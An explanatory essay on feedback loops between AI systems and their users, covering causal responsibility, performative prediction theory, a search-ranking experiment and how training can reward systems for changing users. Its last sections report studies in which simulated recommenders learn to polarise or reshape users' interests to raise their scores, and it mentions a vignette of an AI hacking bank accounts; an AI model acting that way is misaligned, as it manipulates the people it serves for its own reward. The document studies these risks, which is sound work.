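# Responsibility and harm when AI systems and their users change each other

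## How an AI system and its users form a loop

A feedback loop is a process in which a system's actions change the conditions that its later actions respond to. A thermostat and the room it heats form one, and so do many AI systems and the people around them. For example, a recommender picks videos partly based on what a person watched last week, and what the person watches this week depends partly on what the recommender picks. Most such loops are useful or at least harmless. When the result is bad, however, it is hard to decide who is responsible, because each party's conduct partly depends on the other's. Basir (2026), in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, argues that harm in such systems accumulates through many steps that each comply with the rules, and rarely comes from one faulty decision. The steps end in an outcome that people would have rejected had anyone proposed it outright.

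### Three cases

A video recommender chooses which videos a person sees on opening a site or finishing a clip. It relies mostly on records of behaviour. YouTube lists watch history, search history, subscriptions, likes, dislikes and satisfaction surveys among its main signals. The system uses these to predict what the person will want, then fills the homepage and the "Up Next" panel. The person watches some of those videos, which adds to the watch history used for the next predictions. Recommendations lead to more viewing than either subscriptions or search, according to a post on the company's blog, *On YouTube's recommendation system*. The company's choice of signals also matters. YouTube reports in the same post that views immediately fell by 20% when it added watch time to its signals in 2012.

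This much could happen with a viewer whose tastes never moved. The system would just be getting a better picture of them. The harder case is the one where watching changes the tastes, and Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that this is the normal case. Preference shapes behaviour, but behaviour often comes first and produces a new preference, so a recommender that steers behaviour can set off a runaway loop. (Their paper is a call for research and contains no new measurements.)

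A trading agent buys and sells on an exchange without a person approving each trade. It reads the order book, which is the list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices, and sends its own orders. A large sell order uses up the best standing offers to buy, and the price drops. Other traders notice and revise their offers, so the agent's own order has changed the book it reads next. In the simulations of *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025), even an offer to sell 60 lots that merely sat in the book could push the price down, because some of the simulated traders reacted to the imbalance and began selling. A developer who tests an agent on recorded data misses these reactions. *Agentic Limit Order Books* (2026) compares such testing to studying old chess games, and compares trading against agents that react to playing against a chess engine.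 Unlike a viewer who opens a video site, the other traders in this loop never chose to use the system.

A conversational assistant such as ChatGPT takes in the text of the conversation so far and writes a reply. The user reads it and writes something back that they might not otherwise have written, and both messages become part of the next input. Each turn of this loop takes seconds, while the recommender's takes days. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) begins with two American teenagers who died by suicide in 2024 and 2025. Each had formed an intense, dependent attachment to a chatbot and had told it about suicidal thoughts. Their families blamed the chatbots and sued the companies that made them. A transcript in a case like this shows who wrote what and when, but because every message answers an earlier one, it is hard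 to tell from the transcript alone who was leading whom.

### Causal models, and why they usually exclude loops

"Who was leading whom" is a question about causes, and the standard way to make such questions precise is a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, one for each variable, showing how other variables and outside factors fix its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill:

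- gas level = gas connected × knob
- flame = gas level × igniter
- meat cooked = flame × meat on

"Gas connected", "igniter" and "meat on" are each 0 or 1. The knob, gas level, flame and meat each range from 0 to 3, and for the meat, 0 means raw and 3 means well done. The cook sets the inputs, such as the knob and the igniter, from outside the model. If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on, then the gas level and flame are both 3 and the meat comes out well done.

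A causal graph shows the same thing in less detail. An arrow runs from one variable to another if the first appears in the equation for the second. Here, arrows run from the knob to the gas level, from the gas level to the flame, and from the flame to the meat.

The equations are causal, and not merely true, because of how they treat interventions. An intervention sets a variable from outside, replacing the equation that normally fixes it and leaving the others unchanged. Suppose someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it, producing a low flame whatever the gas level. Then "flame = 1" replaces the flame equation, and the meat comes out rare. The gas level is still 3, because changes travel only forward along the arrows. The same calculation shows whether a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if things had been different, is true in the model. "If the flame had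 been low, the meat would have been rare" is true because the meat is rare under the altered equations. Lawyers use a counterfactual of this kind in the "but-for" test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A.

The grill's graph is acyclic, which means that no trail of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) limits its widely used definition of an actual cause (an event that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion) to acyclic models, and *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) does the same for a definition of responsibility. In an acyclic model, the variables can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones. Given the outside factors, we can work out their values in that order and get exactly one solution, so a question about what would have happened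 if something had been different also has exactly one answer.

Adding a feedback loop to the grill can easily leave the model with several solutions or none. Suppose a device reads the meat and sets the knob, and everything else stays switched on, so the meat's value equals the knob's. If the device sets the knob equal to the meat's value, the equations hold when both are 0, meaning the meat is raw, and also when both are 1, 2 or 3. The model then has four solutions and doesn't determine how the meat turns out. If the device instead sets the knob to 3 minus the meat's value, turning down the heat as the meat cooks, there is no solution, because the meat's value would have to be 1.5, which isn't permitted.

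Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, acknowledge both possibilities and sketch a version of their definition that allows for them. They add that they have not checked it against examples, partly because all the standard examples fit acyclic models best. A real device would respond to the meat as it was a moment earlier, and one way to model a loop is to include time in the equations. But the definitions most often used to say who caused what do not, as written, apply to a system whose graph contains a cycle.

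### Responsibility in three senses

In 2018 an Uber test vehicle under automated control killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent and there were also well-documented engineering failures, but only the driver was held criminally liable. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) cites the case as an example of a "liability sink", in which the nearest human operator bears the liability, often because that person is the easiest to sue. The paper draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish several senses of responsibility and set out the conditions for each, so that people can more easily spot unfair outcomes of this kind.

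Causal responsibility is the extent to which a party's conduct brought about an outcome. Porter and colleagues set a low threshold for it, requiring only that the party was one cause, even if there were many others and some were more important. They consider a party blameworthy only if it also could have chosen otherwise in practice, was in a position to foresee the consequences, and fell short of some standard of care or respect for others. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or bear a penalty for it, and its conditions depend on the area of law. For negligence in common-law countries, the defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, and the breach must have caused a harm of the sort that the duty covers.

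Causation and responsibility can each occur without the other. Someone who flips a hotel light switch and sets off a short circuit is a cause of it but, as Beckers points out, not responsible in any moral sense. An employer can be liable for a wrong that an employee commits. *What's my role?* (2024) even holds that a party can be vicariously responsible with no causal contribution, while Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability. The two positions are probably compatible, if the causation requirement applies to the employee's wrong and the law then holds the employer liable for it.

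Porter and colleagues disagree with Beckers about whether an AI system can itself be responsible. Porter and colleagues hold that it can only be a cause, since no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. Beckers wants a definition that programmers could build into an AI system, so he settles for three undemanding conditions: the system had control over its action (which a correctly running program satisfies), the action caused the outcome, and the system believed that another action would have let it avoid responsibility. He considers responsibility in this sense weaker than blame and prior to it. The disagreement matters less for loops than it might seem, because both accounts include a causal condition and neither can be applied if nobody can say what caused what.

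A responsibility judgment is a finding that a particular party is responsible, in one of these senses, for a particular outcome. Different people make such judgments for different purposes. A court looks back at a harm and decides whether a defendant must pay or face punishment. A regulator can act before anyone is hurt, and can consider many firms together. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that autonomous trading agents could cause a "market meltdown" by all responding to one signal in the same way, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). This could happen even if no single agent were at fault. An auditor examines a system's operation and reports on it; in Basir's scheme, the auditor tracks how close a running system has come to a state that society has ruled out.

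Ordinary observers matter too, because their opinions shape policy and they serve on juries. Carro and Lagnado gave 50 people a story in which a user told an AI system to make money and the system, on its own initiative, hacked bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 on average and the user's at 42. In a follow-up, the user explicitly ordered the hacking, and the ratings reversed, to 62 for the AI and 82 for the user. People evidently care about who chose the harmful means. That choice is easy to identify in these stories because the events form a chain in which the user gives an instruction and the AI carries it out. When a viewer and a recommender have been adjusting to each other for six months, there may be no single point at which either one made such a choice.

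### A recommender and one user

A small model makes the difficulty concrete. Let *p* be a user's weekly appetite for sensational video, in hours, and let *a* be the number of hours of it that the recommender shows that week. Two equations connect them:

- next week's appetite = 1 + 0.5*p* + 0.4*a*
- hours shown: *a* = *g* · *p*

The 1 is an hour of new appetite that comes each week from other sources, such as friends, the news or the user's own curiosity. Simulations of recommenders often include something similar. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), for instance, users make some choices independently of what the system suggests. The 0.5 is habit, which carries half of this week's appetite over to the next. The 0.4 is the recommender's influence, so each hour shown adds 24 minutes to next week's appetite. The last number, *g*, is how strongly the recommender responds to the user's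 appetite. At *g* = 1 it shows exactly as many hours as the user wants, at *g* = 0 it shows none, and above 1 it shows more than the user wants. *g* is the only one of the four numbers that the company sets directly.

These values were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and nobody has measured them in a real person. The form of the first equation has a precedent. In *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018) modelled a reader whose new opinion is a weighted average of a fixed prejudice, the previous opinion and the slant of the latest recommended article. Their recommender has to infer the reader's leaning from clicks, whereas the one here is given *p*. They found that personalised recommendations made opinions more extreme, and that extreme opinions brought more clicks. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De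 Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) get a starker result by dropping the prejudice, so that the new opinion depends only on the last opinion and the latest item. Their recommender shows content from one extreme to anyone whose opinion is above the midpoint and from the other extreme to anyone below it. Two groups of users who start with similar opinions then drift to opposite ends of the scale. The constant 1 in the present model acts as the prejudice, which the recommender cannot change.

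The user's appetite starts at 2 hours. It would stay there if the recommender showed no sensational video, since 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. We now set *g* = 1.

| Week | Appetite (*p*) | Hours shown (*a*) | Next week's appetite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.8 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1 + 1.4 + 1.12 = 3.52 |
| 3 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 1 + 1.76 + 1.41 = 4.17 |

In three weeks the appetite has more than doubled. Each rise is a tenth smaller than the one before, so the appetite eventually levels off at a value that can be found by solving the loop's equations.

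The company and the user can each hold the other responsible for the increase. The company can point to the second equation, whose right-hand side at *g* = 1 contains only the user's own appetite. YouTube gives its video creators much the same account of its real system, under the heading "The algorithm follows the audience". The user can reply that, by the first equation, they would have stayed at 2 hours if left alone, and that the extra 0.8 hours in the first week came from what the recommender showed them. The company will answer that it showed 2 hours because the user wanted 2 hours.

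Dividing the hours between the user and the recommender gets harder with every step. In the second week, 1.4 hours come from the user's habit, but 0.4 of those hours are left over from the recommender's effect the week before. Another 1.12 hours come from what the recommender showed, and it would have shown less if the user's appetite had not gone up. Any rule for dividing the total needs a way to assign amounts like these.

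The recommender and the user each only responded to the other, but both are still causally responsible for the rise in the user's appetite. The appetite would have stayed at 2 if the recommender had shown nothing, or if what it showed had not affected the user (0 in place of 0.4). By the but-for test, each response was therefore a cause of the rise. Blame is a separate question because it depends partly on what each party could foresee, and the company has records of a great many users, while the user has only a few weeks of their own experience.

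## Predictions that change what they predict

When a recommender shows people what it predicts they will want, it can help make the prediction true. Long before recommenders existed, social scientists asked whether a public forecast of what people will do can be correct, given that people will read it and react.

Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who later helped to found game theory, argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would set off activity that changed the outcome (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*). In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a different case, the self-fulfilling prophecy. A false rumour that a bank is failing leads depositors to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail.

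In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, showed that a correct public forecast can exist even when it affects the outcome. Suppose some voters lean towards the underdog, so that a candidate's share of the vote is 70% minus a quarter of the share the polls predict. A forecast of 60% then produces 55%, and 50% produces 57.5%, but 56% produces 56%. The general argument requires only that the outcome respond to the forecast without sudden jumps. On a square graph of outcome against forecast, with both running from 0 to 1, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge has to cross the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that these existence proofs don't give an efficient way to find the correct forecast.

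### Retraining on data the model has changed

Most machine learning theory assumes that the data come from a fixed source that no model can affect. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) dropped that assumption. Its first example is a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as risky. The bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and the higher rate makes the applicant more likely to default. Forecasts of traffic and stock prices also affect what they predict.

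Write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and *z* for one data point, such as an applicant's finances together with whether they repaid. The *distribution map* assigns to each θ the distribution of data, D(θ), that results from deploying that model. In causal terms, deploying a model is an intervention that sets θ, and D(θ) describes the population afterwards. A loss function ℓ(*z*; θ) gives the model's error on one data point. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

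PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over *z* from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice on the right, a developer can lower this number by fitting the data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by moving the population to where the loss is lower, which they call steering.

Developers rarely know the distribution map, so they retrain. They deploy a model, collect new data, find the model with the lowest average loss on those data, deploy it, and repeat. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. A stable model may not be optimal, because it has the lowest average loss only on the population that it produced, and another model could have a lower loss on the population that it would itself produce.

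### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point, from any starting model, if the population doesn't react too strongly. Their condition uses three constants:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the population moves. If two models' parameters differ by 1, the data they produce differ by at most ε. (The measure of difference is the average distance by which one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.)
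- β, the smoothness, limits how much the data affect the slope of the loss. Changing a data point by 1 changes the slope, with respect to θ, by at most β. The same limit applies to changing θ by 1.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the least curvature of the loss. The loss is shaped like a bowl, and its slope rises by at least γ for each unit of θ.

Retraining converges if ε is less than γ/β. If two models' parameters differ by 1, their data differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most εβ. The best model for each set of data is where the slope is zero. Since the slope rises by at least γ per unit, the two best models are at most εβ/γ apart. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that number is below 1, retraining leads to the same model from every starting point.

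All of the assumptions are necessary. For example, if the loss is linear in θ instead of bowl-shaped, retraining can jump between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the population reacts.

### Lower loss through more influence

In a simple example, a model has one parameter, θ, its loss is θ²/2 − θ*z*, and deploying it makes the population's average *z* equal to 1 + 0.25θ. The slope of the loss is θ − *z*, so the best θ for any fixed set of data is the average of *z*. The slope changes by 1 when either θ or *z* changes by 1, so β and γ are both 1. If the model shifts everyone's *z* equally, ε is 0.25, well below γ/β.

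Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 1, then 1.25, 1.3125 and 1.328. Each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance to 4/3. At θ = 4/3, the average of *z* is 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, so retraining leaves θ unchanged.

The performative risk, however, is θ²/2 − θ(1 + 0.25θ), or 0.25θ² − θ, and this is lowest at θ = 2.

| Model (θ) | Average of *z* it produces | Best θ for those data | Performative risk |
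|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4/3 (stable) | 1.33 | 1.33 | −0.89 |
| 2 (optimal) | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 |

The optimal model (θ = 2) fits its own data badly, and anyone who retrained on those data would lower θ to 1.5. Its loss is still lower than the stable model's (θ = 4/3) because it raises the population's average by 0.5 instead of 0.33. If a developer switches from the stable model to the optimal one, the loss rises from −0.89 to −0.67 before anyone reacts, then falls to −1 once the population moves, so all of the improvement comes from steering the population.

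The result depends on an extra term in the loss. The loss, θ²/2 − θ*z*, equals half the squared error, (θ − *z*)²/2, minus *z*²/2. On fixed data, *z*²/2 is a constant, so it doesn't affect training. But when the model can change *z*, subtracting *z*²/2 rewards making *z* larger. With squared error alone, the stable and optimal models in this example would both be 4/3.

Squared error doesn't always remove the reward for influence, though. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which a model's prediction of a coin flip biases the coin. In one version, the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. The stable model predicts 75%, which exactly matches the true chance of heads. The optimal model predicts 83%, which raises the true chance to only 77%, but its average squared error is still lower because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

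So "optimal" in this theory can mean "more influential", whether or not the influence is good for anyone. The distance between a stable model and an optimal one shrinks when people react weakly. Perdomo and colleagues showed that it is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data.

### Populations with memory

The distribution map depends only on the deployed model. If a bank deploys the same model today and again in five years, the theory gives the same population both times, whatever the bank deployed in between. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) replaces this map with a transition map, in which the next distribution depends on both the deployed model and the current distribution. The transition map can describe a population in which only a fixed fraction of people adjusts to the new model each round, or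 one in which some groups hear about a new model later than others and are still reacting to an old one. If the process settles, it reaches a population that the model no longer changes and a model that is the best fit for that population.

Memory makes convergence harder. In one of their examples, the next outcome is 1 plus ε times the current outcome plus ε times the model's prediction, and retraining sets the prediction equal to the latest outcome. This is nearly the same as the earlier example of the recommender and user, with ε replacing both the habit (0.5) and the recommender's influence (0.4). Each change in the prediction is 2ε times the one before, so the loop settles only if ε is below one half. Without the memory term, it would settle for any ε below 1.

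For the recommender that shows exactly as many hours as the user wants, the corresponding factor is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, which is only just low enough. If the influence were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the factor would be 1.1 and the user's appetite would grow without limit. An influence of 0.6 would not cause this runaway growth in a user with no habit.

Memory also makes short tests underestimate influence. Suppose the recommender stops responding to the user and keeps showing 2 hours a week. The user's appetite rises from 2 hours to 2.8 after one week, then to 3.2 and 3.4, and approaches 3.6. A one-week test would measure a rise of 0.8 hours, half the eventual rise.

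One remedy is to deploy a model, wait until the population stops changing, and then retrain. Brown and colleagues found that, under suitable limits on sensitivity, ordinary retraining without the wait also reaches a stable pair of model and population. Their bound on the number of rounds is better for ordinary retraining, although waiting can reduce the number of times the developer has to retrain.

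### When no single model is stable

These guarantees all assume that a small change in the model causes a small change in the population. Many real uses break this assumption. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so a tiny change in a prediction can decide whether a student gets help. In the simplest example, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise. No prediction is then stable, and a model retrained on the latest data alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever.

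Strong reactions can make a stable model hard to find even without jumps. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues proved in 2026 that the problem is PPAD-hard in general once ε exceeds γ/β. PPAD is a class of problems, including the search for equilibria in games, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both obstacles by letting the developer choose at random among several models. They use "no-regret" learning algorithms, whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Many ordinary training methods have this property, including gradient descent and retraining on all past data. If a developer runs such an algorithm and then picks at random from all the models it produced, the mixture is approximately stable, and it gets closer to stable the longer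 the algorithm runs. In the example with the jump, a developer who retrains on the average of all past outcomes, rather than only the latest, gets predictions that approach one half. Outcomes of 0 and 1 then occur about equally often, and no other prediction would do better on them.

The theorem assumes nothing about how people respond. It also covers populations with memory and cases where several firms' models affect the same people. Farina and Perdomo conclude that common training methods naturally prevent runaway feedback loops, but the theorem only rules out a developer forever finding that a different model would have fitted the data better. The population may still have changed a lot, or in ways its members dislike.

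Finding an optimal model is much harder than finding a stable one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that a developer can check stability using data from one deployed model. To check optimality, the developer has to know how every other model would have performed on the population it would have produced. That requires either extensive experiments on people or a trustworthy simulation of them.

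Earlier models, even those with memory, assume that the history of deployments fully determines the population. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) drops this assumption, since people also change for reasons unrelated to the model, and compares the developer's choices with a stable or optimal model that changes over time. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) considers a developer who sees only a sample of the population, and finds a conflict between changing people and learning about them. When computed on data about German job seekers, its bound on how badly a model could generalise grew as the model assigned more people to job training.

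### Accuracy and influence

Morgenstern's question now has a fairly complete answer. Perdomo proved that accurate public forecasts can always be produced, and produced efficiently, when the forecast affects the outcome but not the facts on which it was based. Accurate here means calibrated, so that among the cases given a 30% chance, the event happens 30% of the time. Perdomo also requires this within many subgroups. The proof relies on existing algorithms that stay calibrated even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. People who react to a forecast are no harder to predict than such an opponent. The final forecaster picks at random among the forecasters that the algorithm produced along the way.

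These forecasts can nevertheless be nearly useless. In Perdomo's example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is exactly right. Choosing at random between 50% and a very slightly higher figure is right on average, but the event then has about a 50% chance of happening, and the squared error is about 0.25, the worst available. A forecast of 0% would have an error of only 0.01, because the event would then almost certainly not happen.

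By that measure a forecast of 100% is equally good. If the event is a student dropping out of school, the two forecasts have the same error, but one of them leaves the student with a 99% chance of dropping out. Perdomo describes the calibrated forecasts as undesirable because of their error. If a forecast should also be good for the person it concerns, the developer has to write that into the loss.

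A model's accuracy therefore doesn't show that it had no effect on its users. The stable model in the numerical example predicts 4/3 and the average outcome is 4/3, but the average would have been 1 without the model. Someone who looked only at the data would see an excellent predictor and miss that change. Hospitals face a grimmer version of this problem, which is the running example in *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025). A model predicts that a patient will probably die, the doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient dies, and the hospital records the prediction as correct.

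Inaccuracy can mislead too. Fybish and Susnjak's other example is a model that flags patients who are likely to return to hospital soon after discharge. If staff follow up with those patients and keep them well, the model looks wrong because it helped prevent the returns it predicted. The whole purpose of a prediction is often to influence what happens, so it would be odd to require every model to avoid doing so.

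To measure how much a model's predictions changed outcomes, an analyst has to compare them under different predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that ordinary records may not allow this. If a model always gives the same prediction to people with the same characteristics, and its predictions vary smoothly with those characteristics, the analyst may be unable to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the characteristics. Recording the predictions and randomising some of them solves the problem. A video company that defends itself by showing that it accurately predicts what its viewers watch has therefore not yet shown that it only followed their tastes.

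### Measuring how far a firm can move its users

*Performative Power*, by Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, proposes a measure of this kind of influence. It starts with a list of actions a firm could take, such as changes to its ranking algorithm. Each action's effect is the distance between what a user does now and what that user would do under the change, averaged over all users. The firm's performative power is the largest effect on the list.

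In the numerical example, suppose a firm at the stable point could choose any θ from 0 to 2. Moving to 2 would raise everyone's *z* by 1/6 and moving to 0 would lower it by 1/3, so the firm's performative power is 1/3. If the firm could choose only from 1 to 2, its performative power would be 1/6. The measure therefore depends on which alternatives the investigator considers realistic, and a court or regulator would have to defend that choice.

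A firm's performative power limits how much it can gain by steering its users. A firm with none can only adapt to its users as they are, much as a small seller has to accept the market price. In a simple economic model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review, personalised predictions increase performative power, while competition between just two firms with interchangeable services reduces it to zero. Real platforms are rarely interchangeable, because people have their history and contacts on them.

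*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) applied the measure in the field. Its case study was the European Commission's 2017 decision, upheld by the EU's highest court in 2024, to fine Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring Google's own comparison shopping service. Google had moved rival services down its search results and put its own in eye-catching boxes. The study aimed to measure how many clicks such changes redirect.

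The researchers had no access to Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results page on the user's own computer before it appeared. For each new search, the extension chose at random between the original page and one of six altered versions. Some versions swapped two of the top three results, and others hid the advertisements or shopping boxes. The extension never added content and took only about 40 milliseconds. From September 2023 to January 2024, it recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 participants, almost all on Google. The researchers discarded each person's first four days, in case people behaved differently while they were aware of the study.

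The top result normally received 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it received 24%, a loss of 44% of its traffic. When it moved down two places, it lost more than half. On searches where a shopping box naturally appeared, a one-place drop combined with advertisements and boxes reduced the top result's clicks by 66%, compared with a page that had neither change. These differences show that stable preferences alone did not determine what people clicked.

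In every arrangement the researchers tried, the first result got the most clicks. They note that each ranking is therefore close to performatively stable. A developer who retrained a simple ranking on the clicks would find that the data supported whatever order was already in place. Google's original order did have some merit, since its top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension moved them there.

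Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then estimated what this could mean for a rival shopping site. Suppose 80% of its visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive when the site is in one of the top two places. If the changes remove about 53% of those clicks, Google can redirect about 30% of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53). The 80% is close to a figure in the Commission's decision, but the 70% is an assumption.

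The researchers had personally contacted the participants, so the exact percentages may not hold for the general public. However, the Commission's decision reported a similar loss for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to this group. The experiment also measured clicks and treated each search as independent of earlier ones, which is a more important limit for understanding feedback loops. It shows that a platform can change what people choose from a page within seconds, but it wasn't designed to detect a change in what they want, or any effect that builds up over weeks, as the recommender user's appetite does.

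## How training can reward changing the user

The search experiment measured what a platform can change. Whether a system learns to use that ability depends on how its developer scores it. Most scores come from what users do after the system acts, such as clicks, hours watched or a thumbs up. A system can raise such a score by serving its users better, or by ending up with users who are easier to serve. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes two ways the latter can happen. The system can change its users' interests, or change who uses it, for instance by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict.

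### Scoring one week or two

The recommender in the small model gets a weekly score of *p·a* − *a*²/2, where *p* is the user's appetite in hours and *a* is the hours shown. For any given appetite, the score peaks at *p*²/2 when *a* equals *p*, then falls because the user is getting more than they want. Although the formula has no term for changing the user, raising their appetite from 2 hours to 4 raises the maximum weekly score from 2 points to 8.

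A recommender trained to maximise this week's score shows 2 hours to a user who wants 2. Suppose the company instead trains it on the total score for two weeks. The hours shown in week 1, *a*, also affect the user's appetite in week 2, which is 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.4*a*, or 2 + 0.4*a*. In week 2 the recommender does best by matching that appetite, for a score of (2 + 0.4*a*)²/2. Adding the first week's score, 2*a* − *a*²/2, gives a total of 2 + 2.8*a* − 0.42*a*², which is highest when *a* is 3.33.

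| Trained on | Hours shown, week 1 | Score, week 1 | Appetite, week 2 | Score, week 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This week only | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.92 | 5.92 |
| Both weeks | 3.33 | 1.11 | 3.33 | 5.56 | 6.67 |

The two-week recommender at first gives the user more than they want. This loses 0.89 points in week 1 but gains 1.64 in week 2, because the user's appetite has grown. The one-week recommender also increases the user's appetite, but only as a side effect, since its training did not reward the increase.

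Recommenders have traditionally been trained for short-term results. More recently, companies including YouTube and Meta have tried reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), one of the original reasons was to reduce clickbait, which gets the next click but annoys people later. However, a system trained to maximise reward over many steps can also increase that reward by changing a user over several weeks.

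### How selection brings the incentive back

Krueger and colleagues showed that training only on immediate results is not always safe. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise the score, and *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it were absent. A change to the training procedure can lead the learner to act on a hidden incentive, even if the scoring stays the same.

Their test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and adds a full point on the next turn, so a learner that counts only the current turn should always defect. With ordinary training, it did. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the learners now often cooperated, although each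 one still trained only on its current reward. When the outer loop compared scores, a learner that had been cooperating for a while was gaining points from its earlier moves, so the outer loop copied it.

The same thing can happen in the small model. Say the company runs two versions, one showing exactly what the user wants (*g* = 1) and one showing 20% more (*g* = 1.2). In week 1 the second version scores lower, 1.92 points against 2. By week 2 its user's appetite is 2.96 hours instead of 2.8, and it scores higher, 4.21 against 3.92. If the company picks the winner on week 2 results, it keeps the version that left its user with the larger appetite, even though neither version's choices took later weeks into account.

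Choosing among versions of a model that have each been running for a while rewards changing the population, because each version is judged by how well it does on the population it produced (its performative risk). Companies routinely choose among versions this way. Retraining on the latest data, as in the previous section, doesn't reward a model for changing the population. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that the usual cycle of retraining and tuning could push a recommender towards long-term manipulative strategies, but they did not measure this.

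Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They designed the simulated users to grow more interested in whatever topic it put at the top, and to come back more often if they liked what they saw. Adding the outer loop made predictions accurate sooner, but it also moved users' interests further and changed the user base faster. (After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated.) The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that the incentive doesn't affect weak systems.

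The researchers' remedy, *context swapping*, repeatedly moves each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that another learner gets the benefit of its influence. This worked well in the prisoner's dilemma but failed in the news simulation. Short-sightedness was hard to guarantee even without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method, kept cooperating in three of five runs when it was set to ignore the future entirely. Its current move was usually the same as its last one, so cooperation and high reward tended to occur together in its data.

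### Two ways to end up with an easier user

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, used Q-learning that counted future reward. Their recommender made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and its only data about the user were their clicks. A "strong left" user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. The researchers also included an effect reported in some studies of social media, in which people who see a lot of content from the other political side become more attached to their own.

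The learned strategy for left-wing users had three phases. The recommender first showed left-wing and centrist articles to infer the user's politics. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which got few clicks but made the user more partisan. For the second half, it showed left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often. The strategy for right-wing users was the same with left and right swapped. The simulation made centrists immune to this effect, and the recommender showed them centrist articles. This difference is good evidence that the strategy depended on influencing users.

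A cruder rule earned similar totals, however. It recommended at random for the first third and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because training kept producing the polarising strategy when a harmless one was nearly as good. It also means a company in this position could have ruled out the polarising strategy and still achieved a similar total.

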